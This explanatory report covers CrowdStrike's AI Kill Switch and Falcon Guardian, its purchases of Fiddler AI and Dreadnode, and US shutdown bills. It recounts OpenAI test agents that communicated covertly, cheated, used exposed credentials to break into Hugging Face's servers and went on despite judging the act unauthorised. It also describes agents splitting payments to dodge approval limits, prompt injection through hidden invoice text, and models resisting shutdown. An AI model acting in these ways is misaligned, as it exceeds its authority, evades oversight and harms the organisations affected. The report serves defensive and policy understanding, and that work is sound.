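# CrowdStrike's AI agent kill switch and its agreements to buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode (November 2026)

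## The announcement of 3 November 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

The AI Kill Switch lets a company's security staff cut off an AI agent. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike launched the switch on 3 November 2026 at Fal.Con Europe, its conference in Barcelona. It adds to Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike's product for finding, watching and controlling a company's AI agents.

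On the same day, CrowdStrike announced agreements to buy two startups, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. Fiddler AI's software records and explains what agents do, and Dreadnode's software attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. CrowdStrike did not disclose the prices, but The Wall Street Journal put the total at $495 million, according to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026). CrowdStrike's shares rose a little more than 1 percent that day, according to *CrowdStrike出手对付失控智能体，推出“AI终止开关”切断权限！* (财联社, 2026), from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press.

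CrowdStrike, based in Austin, Texas, is best known for endpoint detection and response (EDR). An endpoint is a device that runs programs, such as a laptop or a server. The customer installs a small program, the Falcon sensor, on each one. The sensor records which programs start, which files they change and which network addresses they contact, and CrowdStrike's software compares that record with known signs of an attack. When something matches, the sensor can block the program, or security staff can disconnect the machine from the network. In its release on Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike (2026) claimed to have pioneered EDR and to run on hundreds of millions of devices. These claims help to explain its strategy. Falcon Guardian works through the same sensor, as NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian* points out, so CrowdStrike can offer it to customers who already have the sensor installed.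 The company calls the new product category AI detection and response (AIDR), by analogy with EDR. Most of what the public knows about how these products work comes from CrowdStrike and the two startups.

### How an AI agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To turn it into an agent, developers write an ordinary program that calls the model in a loop. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a mail client or a search function. The model replies with the name of a tool and instructions for using it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which can then request another tool. The loop ends when the model returns a final message instead.

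In an invented example, a manufacturer uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent has access to the accounts department's email, a database of suppliers and purchase orders, and the payment system. A packaging firm emails an invoice for €12,000. The model answers the program's first request with an instruction to open the message, and the second with an instruction to find the matching purchase order. The database returns an order for the same amount, along with the supplier's bank account. The model's third instruction is to pay €12,000 into that account, and its fourth is to send the supplier a confirmation. In reply to the fifth request, it reports that it has finished. Nobody at the manufacturer approves any of the four actions.

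In this example, the model only returns text, and the program around it turns that text into a payment. The program must send the model another request for each further step. An agent that loses its model access (its ability to send those requests) therefore cannot choose what to do next, even though its program is still running and its passwords still work.

Developers often connect an agent to its tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through this protocol. The maker of the payment system, for example, might supply a server with functions to list and create payments, and any agent that follows the standard could use both. A malicious server puts the agents that use it at risk, and CrowdStrike's (2026) list of autumn releases includes a way to find such servers before they enter a customer's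 systems.

### Where a company can watch or stop an agent

The manufacturer could intervene at four places, and the first is the agent's route to the model. An organisation can send its requests to AI models through a single server, called an AI gateway, and log, filter or refuse them there. If the invoice agent's requests go through a gateway, staff can read the invoice as the model received it and the payment order the model returned. If they refuse further requests, the agent stalls at its current step. The AI Kill Switch worked at the gateway on the day it launched, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026).

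The agent's program also has to run on a device, such as an accountant's laptop. On that endpoint, a sensor can record the files the program opens and the other programs it starts, and staff can shut it down. CrowdStrike based its case for Falcon Guardian on this control at the endpoint. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026), the company argues that the device is where an agent reasons, plans and runs code. This is only partly right for an agent that uses a hosted model. The code runs on the device, but the model's reasoning happens in the provider's data centre, and only the text sent to and from the model passes through the laptop. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in this argument, because its sensor is already on many devices.

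To read the mailbox or order a payment, the agent must present a password, key or temporary token that belongs to an account. Security staff call this layer of credentials identity. CrowdStrike (2026) observed in a blog post on Falcon Guardian that agents often act with the full permissions of the users they serve. An invoice agent with the accountant's permissions can do whatever the accountant can. The manufacturer could instead give the agent its own account with fewer rights. CrowdStrike sells a service for this, which issues agents short-lived and narrowly limited credentials. If staff withdraw the credentials, the agent's loop keeps running, but the payment system rejects its next order.

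Finally, the applications themselves can enforce limits. The manufacturer can set its payment system to hold any transfer above €10,000 until a manager approves it, and its mail system to refuse messages from the agent to unknown addresses. Rules like these apply no matter who or what sends the order, but someone has to set them up separately in each application. In a blog post that Deutscher quotes, Michael Devins, a director of product marketing at CrowdStrike, gives a slightly different breakdown: endpoints, identities, cloud environments, web-based applications and browsers. For the invoice agent, a cloud environment would be the rented server it runs on instead of the laptop, and a browser would be another way into its applications.

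### Harm without a break-in, and the word "rogue"

An access check establishes whether an account may perform an operation, not whether the operation makes sense. The invoice agent has a valid account and the right to pay suppliers, so an order to pay the wrong supplier passes the check. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) describes this as the gap that the two purchases address, since an agent with proper credentials and approved tools can still decide badly, disregard its instructions or report work it never did.

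Security staff call the risk posed by an organisation's own employees insider risk. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) extends the term to AI agents, which can improvise while using legitimate credentials. AJ Shipley, CrowdStrike's chief product officer, says the hardest case is an agent that behaves abnormally without breaking a rule, "because there's no violation to catch" (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*). CrowdStrike's proposed answer, announced the day after the AI Kill Switch, is software that learns how each agent and the person behind it normally behave and flags departures from that behaviour. A newly installed agent presumably has no past behaviour for the software to learn from.

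An attacker can cause this kind of harm by hijacking the agent. A common method is prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. It works because the model receives the employer's task and the contents of a stranger's email as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which instructions it should follow. A fraudster could send the manufacturer an invoice with a line in white type on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The accountant wouldn't see the line, but the model would read it and may pay the fraudster, without the fraudster having to steal a password. CrowdStrike (2025) called prompt injection "a frontier security problem" when it made its first AIDR product generally available. A related method, the jailbreak, is a prompt that leads a model to break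 its own safety rules, and it often comes from the person using the model.

The agent may also make a mistake. It might read €1,200.00 as €120,000, pay the same invoice twice, or tell the accountant it made a payment when it hadn't. These errors involve no attacker and no attempt by the agent to get around anything.

An agent can also pursue its task in ways nobody approved. Suppose the payment system holds transfers above €10,000 for a manager's approval, and the accountant has told the agent to clear the backlog by Friday. The agent could split the €12,000 invoice into two payments of €6,000. The supplier would get the right sum, but the manager would see neither payment because both are under the limit.

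Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute produced more alarming behaviour of this sort. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports that the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, about 8 percent, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that nobody had approved. These included an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public open-source project and a campaign of deception to win a maintainer's approval. The agents did not need to escape their sandbox, the closed environment in which the tests ran. Bhushan attributes the behaviour to agents being able to do more than their testers intended to authorise. Models working on hacking problems are probably more likely than an invoice agent to use such methods, so the 8 percent figure does not indicate how often office software would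 do so. But an invoice agent could also have more access than intended, because the email access that lets it confirm a payment may also let it write to anybody.

Bhushan contrasts the British runs with OpenAI's research evaluations, in which models got round the controls meant to isolate them and reached the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Vendors and journalists use "rogue" for agents that are hijacked, agents that make mistakes and agents that improvise. Under a heading about rogue agents, CrowdStrike promises to terminate "malicious agents", which seems to mean hijacked ones. Alspach uses "rogue" both for agents that attackers have compromised and for agents that have begun to stray from their tasks for any reason. Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn’t rebellion. It’s obedience*, argues that security teams usually mean something more mundane,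 an agent that does exactly what people told or permitted it to do. That description fits the split invoice well but fits the OpenAI models poorly, because they circumvented controls that OpenAI had set up to contain them.

These differences affect how to respond. After a hijack, stopping one agent does not remove the danger, because the fraudster can send the same invoice to another. An agent that misread a number needs a correction and perhaps a better model. An agent that improvises may look for a way around a block. CrowdStrike makes this last point in the Fiddler announcement, which Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes as saying that agents "hit an obstacle, find another path".

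George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's co-founder and chief executive, presents the launch and the deals as a move from security to safety. In a post that Otto quotes, Kurtz says security meant keeping adversaries out, while safety means letting AI run at full speed with a human in control. By this distinction, the fraudster's invoice is a security problem, and the misread number and the split payment are safety problems.

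### Testing agents and recording what they do

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Before letting its agent handle real money, the manufacturer might send it fifty doctored invoices and count how many it pays. Dreadnode sells software that automates red teaming. According to Otto, the software runs known attacks, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, against models and agent systems and ranks the weaknesses it finds by severity.

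Observability means recording what a system does in enough detail to reconstruct its behaviour afterwards. For an agent, that means keeping each text sent to the model, each reply, each use of a tool and each result, in order. Explainability covers methods meant to identify why a model or agent produced a given output or action, which is much harder than keeping the record. When it announced the Fiddler deal, CrowdStrike (2026) promised its customers both, along with proof that an agent had kept to its task.

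Suppose the €12,000 goes to an account that nobody at the manufacturer recognises. The bank's records show only a valid payment order from a valid user. With a full record of the agent's run, an investigator could search everything the model read for the account number. If the number is in a hidden line of the supplier's email, somebody has probably attacked the agent. If it appears nowhere, the model probably made it up.

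## 2024 to August 2026: governments ask for a way to shut AI down

A manufacturer can stop its own invoice agent but not the model behind it, which a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs for many customers. Governments began asking for ways to stop the models themselves in 2024. The early texts differ considerably on what stopping means and who would have to do it.

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. The commitments are voluntary. They cover what a company builds or releases and include no means of stopping a system that is already running, though some news reports called them a kill switch.

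The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force that August, contains the most literal requirement for a stop button. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. Their makers must design them so that the person overseeing a system can interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys. An agent that pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the developer of a large general-purpose model, the kind that underlies such agents,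 to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine developers that don't comply.

California's legislature came closest to requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024, covered very large models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant halting the training, the model and any modified versions. Supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download, objected that a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then limited the requirement to models under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost while ignoring how risky their uses were.

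The state laws that followed required less. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Wiener's second attempt in California, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has no shutdown requirement. In Britain, the government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, Hale reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). The remark in the title suggests one reason, that a British switch would do little about models built in the United States.

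Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, and no statute dealt with shutting down a model, so the federal government had to improvise. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call (2026).

### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

The case lawmakers now cite most often began at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when the company was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. One of the tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran in sandboxes, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products.

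According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble started weeks earlier, during training. From May onwards, agents meant to work separately left messages for one another in a shared internal system, and some gained access to the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the shared system out of service. Security staff repaired and rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the messages, and the tests resumed. Those leading the repair did not realise that the agents had been communicating, or what this implied. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

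Agents stuck on their tasks then went looking for answers on outside services. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet. Over the next few days agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model carried out most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a second OpenAI model, also copied some private test data into a public dataset. One agent's recorded reasoning included the sentence "This is arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion went on.

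OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They carried on because they had read in a public description of the test that the answer alone was not enough to pass. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

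Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, over unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's own network. By then, agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster there. Staff began stopping the test runs that day and connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face, then disclosed its part publicly on 21 July. It later quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs.

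Agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI took its first steps to stop them eight days later. OpenAI was running the tests itself and could end them once its staff understood what was happening, but they had missed or misread the earlier signs. A law that required only the ability to shut a model down would therefore not have shortened the delay.

Hugging Face's public account broadly fits OpenAI's, though the two are not independent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to the report Hugging Face published in late July. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and called the incident "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, check its findings. CrowdStrike launched Falcon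 Guardian six days after OpenAI published its full report. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's report.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The incident drew a great deal of attention to the bill, but it cannot have shaped the version on Lieu's website, which is dated 13 July, before OpenAI knew of the break-in. The bill has no connection with CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, which came out in November.

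The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, and, together with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through the director of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would revise these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

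DHS would also have 90 days to issue rules requiring each company to maintain four technical abilities. The company must be able to stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing any output. It must also be able to terminate users' access to the system, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS considers a risk, and "shut down such technology". The bill does not define that last phrase, which leaves open whether it covers halting the training of a model, as SB 1047 expressly did.

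In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu and Moran describe the bill as a duty to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down a system. But throttling, which means slowing a model down or limiting its computing power, is not among the four abilities. It appears in a list of milder measures, along with disabling a single capability and moving customers to an earlier version of the model. DHS "shall consider" these measures when it writes the rules, but could leave them out.

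The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
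- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The order must be proportionate to the incident and may call for any of the four abilities. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and warn operators and users where it can. DHS would verify the shutdown, for example through an audit or an on-site inspection, and report to Congress. A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The request fails if the secretary has not answered after five days. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

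Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Breaking the rules could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. At $20 million a day, a company that just meets the $500 million revenue test would owe an amount equal to that revenue after 25 days.

Lieu's bill might well not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the company must offer the system to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. DHS could try to argue that the test ended when the model reached Hugging Face's servers, since the bill defines red teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but the model would still have been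 unreleased. Lieu's office nevertheless cites the break-in as one of two incidents whose problems the bill addresses. It attributes the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later said played the smaller part.

### The bill's prospects after the November elections

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January. Otherwise the bill will lapse, and Lieu and Moran will have to introduce it again.

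The elections improved the bill's chances in the next Congress more than in this one. Democrats will control the House from January, and on 18 November they elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the chamber. As Broadband Breakfast notes, this gives him a place in the leadership that sets the House's agenda. The bill would still need a Senate majority and the president's signature. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September, is voluntary and gives DHS no power to order a shutdown. The accord could make a law seem less urgent to reluctant members, but on 9 November Lieu was still pressing for a vote.

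A similar proposal has already failed in the Senate. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The companies would decide whether to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which was enough to block the request. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended mandate that could reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Kennedy as saying that an AI bill would probably be "impossible" during the lame-duck session too.

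Lieu's bill also has to compete with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on the oversight of advanced AI. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu accepts that federal rules could displace weaker state ones but would reject a bill that prevents states from going further. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that moves towards Lieu's position, but no new bill text. The kill switch bill doesn't mention state AI laws, so Congress could pass it without settling that dispute.

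### Whether a legal shutdown duty could work

Critics argue that an emergency stop is far too complicated to implement across many systems, data centres and models, Subin (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*. Many identical copies of a popular model run in several data centres, some of which may belong to cloud companies that sell access to the model themselves. Developers can fairly easily turn away customers' requests, as they already do when they ban an account, but stopping every copy is harder. Copies that a developer uses for research don't depend on the public service, so closing that service would leave them running, as it would have left OpenAI's test agents running in July.

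Shutting a model down completely would also cut off customers who have done nothing wrong, including any hospital or utility that relies on it. The bill requires DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but for an emergency order it requires only that the action be proportionate.

If a company could not or would not stop its model, the government might try to cut the electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this fast enough. Officials would first have to find out where the system was running, and on-site backup power might then keep it going, as it did at data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials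 can identify, but they call it a weak backstop even then. They expect a forced shutdown to go through the courts, and they criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. This criticism only partly fits the Lieu bill, which requires companies to build shutdown mechanisms in advance and has DHS check that they used them. But the bill relies on fines and lawsuits for enforcement, and these would not work quickly on a company that had lost control of its model.

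Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it is justified. The Lieu bill names who decides, but it is looser about when, because its loss-of-control category has no minimum level of harm. If a fraudster's hidden instruction led an invoice agent to pay the wrong account, the model behind it would be pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor the manufacturer intended. Read literally, the bill would cover this incident. A shutdown would hardly be proportionate, but the developer might have to report every such case it learned of.

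Another objection is that a model might resist being shut down. Semafor notes that advanced models can copy themselves to other computers, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that researchers have caught models trying all three. Supporters of the bill cite the same evidence as a reason to act soon. The bill treats interference with a shutdown as grounds for an emergency order, but an order to the developer would not stop a copy on a machine the developer doesn't control.

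That problem is unavoidable with open-weight models, because once a developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and the developer cannot stop them. Hugging Face did this in July, when it ran a Chinese model on its own systems to help counter the break-in, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). The Chinese developer could not have switched that copy off even if DHS had ordered it to, which in this case helped the defenders. The bill may not cover a developer that only publishes weights for download and sells no hosted service. It does direct DHS to consider how developers make weights available when it revises the definitions, but a wider definition would not give a developer control over copies it has already released.

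Lieu responds to criticism that a shutdown is too blunt by saying it would be a last resort, after milder restrictions have failed. He also argues that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," and the improvised export controls of June support him on this. But the bill does not itself require companies to be able to throttle a model, so whether milder steps come first depends more on DHS than Lieu's description suggests. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that allow cars to go fast, and expects developers who have them to win customers. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability, which is evidence that the idea is popular but not that it would work.

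On CNBC in August, Lieu argued for passing the bill this year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). This is a fair reason to start with the models that a developer can still switch off. It may not hold for long, because OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

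## September 2025 to September 2026: how CrowdStrike built Falcon Guardian

In September 2025, CrowdStrike began assembling products, partly by buying startups, to help companies whose own AI agents go wrong, such as a manufacturer with a malfunctioning invoice agent. It launched Falcon Guardian a year later. Proposed shutdown laws would not help such a manufacturer because they would bind the developers of AI models.

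### From filtering prompts to watching devices

On 16 September 2025 CrowdStrike announced an agreement to buy Pangea, a startup whose software reads the text passing between an AI model and the people or programs that use it. CRN's *CrowdStrike To Expand AI Security Portfolio With Deal To Acquire Pangea* (2025) reported a price of $260 million. In a blog post on the deal, CrowdStrike (2025) said the software looks for malicious instructions and sensitive data, such as passwords. It can also stop an agent's risky tool calls and block public chatbots while leaving a company's internal one open.

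CrowdStrike claimed that Pangea caught prompt injections and jailbreaks with "up to 99 percent efficacy" in under 30 milliseconds. These figures came from internal benchmark tests, according to a footnote in the press release (CrowdStrike, 2025). A year later, the company was still claiming 99 percent, with a response time under 100 milliseconds, according to NAND Research, which wants to see whether the claim holds up in independent tests against real attacks. Even if the filter has only a 1 percent chance of missing each doctored invoice, independently of the others, a fraudster who sends 50 has about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of getting at least one through.

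Pangea's technology became Falcon AI Detection and Response (Falcon AIDR), which CrowdStrike made generally available on 15 December 2025. The main addition was a choice of places to run the filter. CrowdStrike offered extensions for four browsers, code that developers could build into their own applications, connections to four makes of AI gateway, and a proxy for MCP (CrowdStrike, 2025). The proxy relays data between an agent and an MCP server and checks it on the way. According to CrowdStrike's documentation, it also works with desktop applications whose code the customer can't change. The filter can report, redact or block what it finds, according to Lapine's (2025) release note.

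In January 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy two more startups, SGNL and Seraphic. SGNL's software controls what an account can access. Accounts usually keep their permissions until somebody removes them, which security staff call standing privileges. According to CrowdStrike's (2026) announcement of the SGNL deal, the software keeps checking the user, the device and their behaviour while the account is in use, and can withdraw access before the session ends.

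Seraphic's software runs inside ordinary web browsers such as Chrome and Safari, where it can stop people and agents from copying or uploading sensitive data. CrowdStrike (2026) said the software would also protect browser sessions on computers without a full security program installed, such as a contractor's own laptop. The Falcon sensor cannot monitor those computers.

On 23 March CrowdStrike promoted the Falcon sensor's existing record of activity on each device as a way to monitor AI agents. Security staff could use the record to trace suspicious activity to the program that started it. CrowdStrike (2026) counted more than 1,800 different AI applications on its customers' devices, with nearly 160 million instances.

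The press release also described prompt filtering for desktop applications such as ChatGPT and Claude in the present tense. In a technical post on the same day, CrowdStrike (2026) called this feature "pre-beta", a stage before wider customer testing, and expected to release it the following quarter. CrowdStrike also promised in the post to release a filter for Microsoft Copilot Studio agents in the quarter that ended in April, but it did not announce the release until 30 July. Such delays are common in software, but they are a reason to treat the company's release dates as targets.

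In June CrowdStrike promoted links between Falcon AIDR and AI gateways from eight companies, including Databricks, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A customer that already routes its AI traffic through one of these gateways can have Falcon AIDR check prompts and replies there, without rebuilding its applications. CrowdStrike (2026) called this a growing ecosystem, though four of the eight were already on its list in December.

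A day earlier, CrowdStrike had introduced Continuous Identity for AI Agents, built on SGNL's technology. CrowdStrike (2026) says the service authorises each action based on who owns the agent, who is calling it and the current risk. If Falcon AIDR detects an attempt to manipulate an agent, it can trigger Continuous Identity to withdraw the agent's access, according to a CrowdStrike blog post.

### How Falcon Guardian works

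CrowdStrike launched Falcon Guardian, the successor to Falcon AIDR, in Las Vegas on 1 September 2026. It combines AIDR's prompt filter with the sensor's record of activity on the device. AJ Shipley, the chief product officer, explained the change by saying that Pangea had protected prompts written by people, whereas "agents don't type, they act" (Smith, 2026, *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian Secures Autonomous AI Agents*).

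Guardian starts with an inventory. The sensor looks for agents, including dormant ones, on Windows and Mac computers, and records who deployed each agent and its security status. The inventory also includes agents that employees installed without approval, which CrowdStrike calls shadow agents. CrowdStrike's launch material does not explain how the sensor recognises an unfamiliar agent, which is a significant gap because an agent can be a short, ordinary program that calls a model in a loop. One an employee wrote at home is probably harder to spot than a well-known product.

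Guardian then links a user's request to its effects. Operating systems keep track of which program started which, so if an agent runs a script that opens a file of supplier data, the sensor can trace the file access back to the agent. Guardian adds the earlier steps, including the user's prompt, the account the agent used, the tools it called and any "skills", which are add-on instructions for particular tasks. CrowdStrike calls the combined record the Agent Graph.

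An analyst can use this record to trace a stolen file back to the prompt that led to it. The analyst can also start from a malicious skill, find the affected agents and block the skill across the company, a use that CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026) previewed in July. CrowdStrike promises the full link from prompt to effect only for "supported agents".

Administrators can also decide which agents may run. Guardian blocks any agent that is not on the approved list, according to SiliconANGLE, though CrowdStrike says this applies only to supported types of agent. A company could permit Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ban OpenClaw, an open-source agent that reached millions of installations in early 2026. The rule applies to a type of agent, not to what the agent does, so it would not stop a permitted agent from paying a fraudster.

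By late November, CrowdStrike's product page divided Guardian's controls on the device into three layers: hooks inside the agent, inspection of network traffic, and visibility into the operating system.

A hook is a point at which the agent's own program pauses and calls another program before continuing. CrowdStrike can use hooks only in agents that support them. Its product page lists Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode and Cursor, which are all mainly tools for writing software. CrowdStrike's technical documentation page *Claude Code Collector* describes three hooks in Claude Code, which run when the user submits a prompt, before the agent uses a tool, and after the tool has finished. Each hook sends the relevant text to CrowdStrike's servers, which check it against the customer's rules and reply with a decision to allow or block it. For text going to or from a tool, the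 servers can also return an altered version, for example with a bank account number removed.

These hooks do not capture the model's replies, its extended reasoning or the standing instructions that its developer gave it, or show which model the agent is using. An employee may also be able to delete the hooks from the agent's settings. CrowdStrike advises companies to put them in a managed settings file, which only an administrator can change.

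Network inspection covers the AI traffic entering and leaving the device, so it should detect some agents that have no hooks, but it misses work that stays on the device. The operating-system layer covers that work through the sensor's record of programs and files. This record would show a script deleting a folder even if the agent had no hooks and used a model stored on the same device. On its own, the record does not show what the user asked the agent to do.

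### The invoice agent under Falcon Guardian

Suppose the manufacturer has built its invoice agent on Claude Code and runs it on the accountant's Windows laptop. Guardian lists the agent and links it to the accountant, and the company's rules allow Claude Code to run. The accountant asks the agent to process the day's invoices. A hook sends this request to CrowdStrike, which finds nothing wrong.

The agent then opens the packaging firm's email. After the mail tool fetches the message, another hook sends the text for checking. This is Guardian's best chance to catch a fraudster's hidden line about a new bank account, because the prompt filter looks for this kind of instruction.

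If the filter misses the line, the model orders a payment of €12,000 to the fraudster. A hook sends CrowdStrike the details before the payment tool runs, but little in them looks suspicious, because the agent is using an approved tool to pay a plausible amount into an ordinary bank account. To catch the fraud here, the manufacturer would need a check that compares the account number with its supplier database. The hook that runs after the payment is too late to stop it.

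Guardian would be more useful once somebody noticed the loss. An investigator could trace the payment to the email, then look for other agents that had opened it. The manufacturer could warn its bank and block the fraudster's address before another agent paid.

The split invoice is harder to catch because each of the agent's two €6,000 payments is within the rules. Montenegro (2026) argues in *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution* that permission depends on the goal of a task, and that "no runtime layer can reconstruct intent that was never recorded". Guardian would have a record of the accountant's request to clear the backlog by Friday, but not of the manufacturer's wish for a manager to see every large invoice, unless somebody had written that down as a rule in Guardian as well as in the payment system.

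CrowdStrike's threat hunters saw something similar at a real company. An agent assigned to share internal project files with colleagues chose a public file-sharing service as the most efficient way. No attacker had compromised it. CrowdStrike's white paper *AIDR* says that the agent finished the task and exposed the data, while CrowdStrike's July blog post says only that it tried to. A sensor on the device could detect such an upload, but a rule would block it only if someone had thought to forbid that service.

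### A separate identity for each agent

The day after the Guardian launch, CrowdStrike introduced the Agentic Identity Provider, or Agentic IdP. An identity provider checks who is logging in and confirms that person's identity to other applications. Employees have their own entries in it, but agents often use the login of the person they work for. If the invoice agent uses the accountant's login, the payment system can't distinguish the agent's orders from the accountant's.

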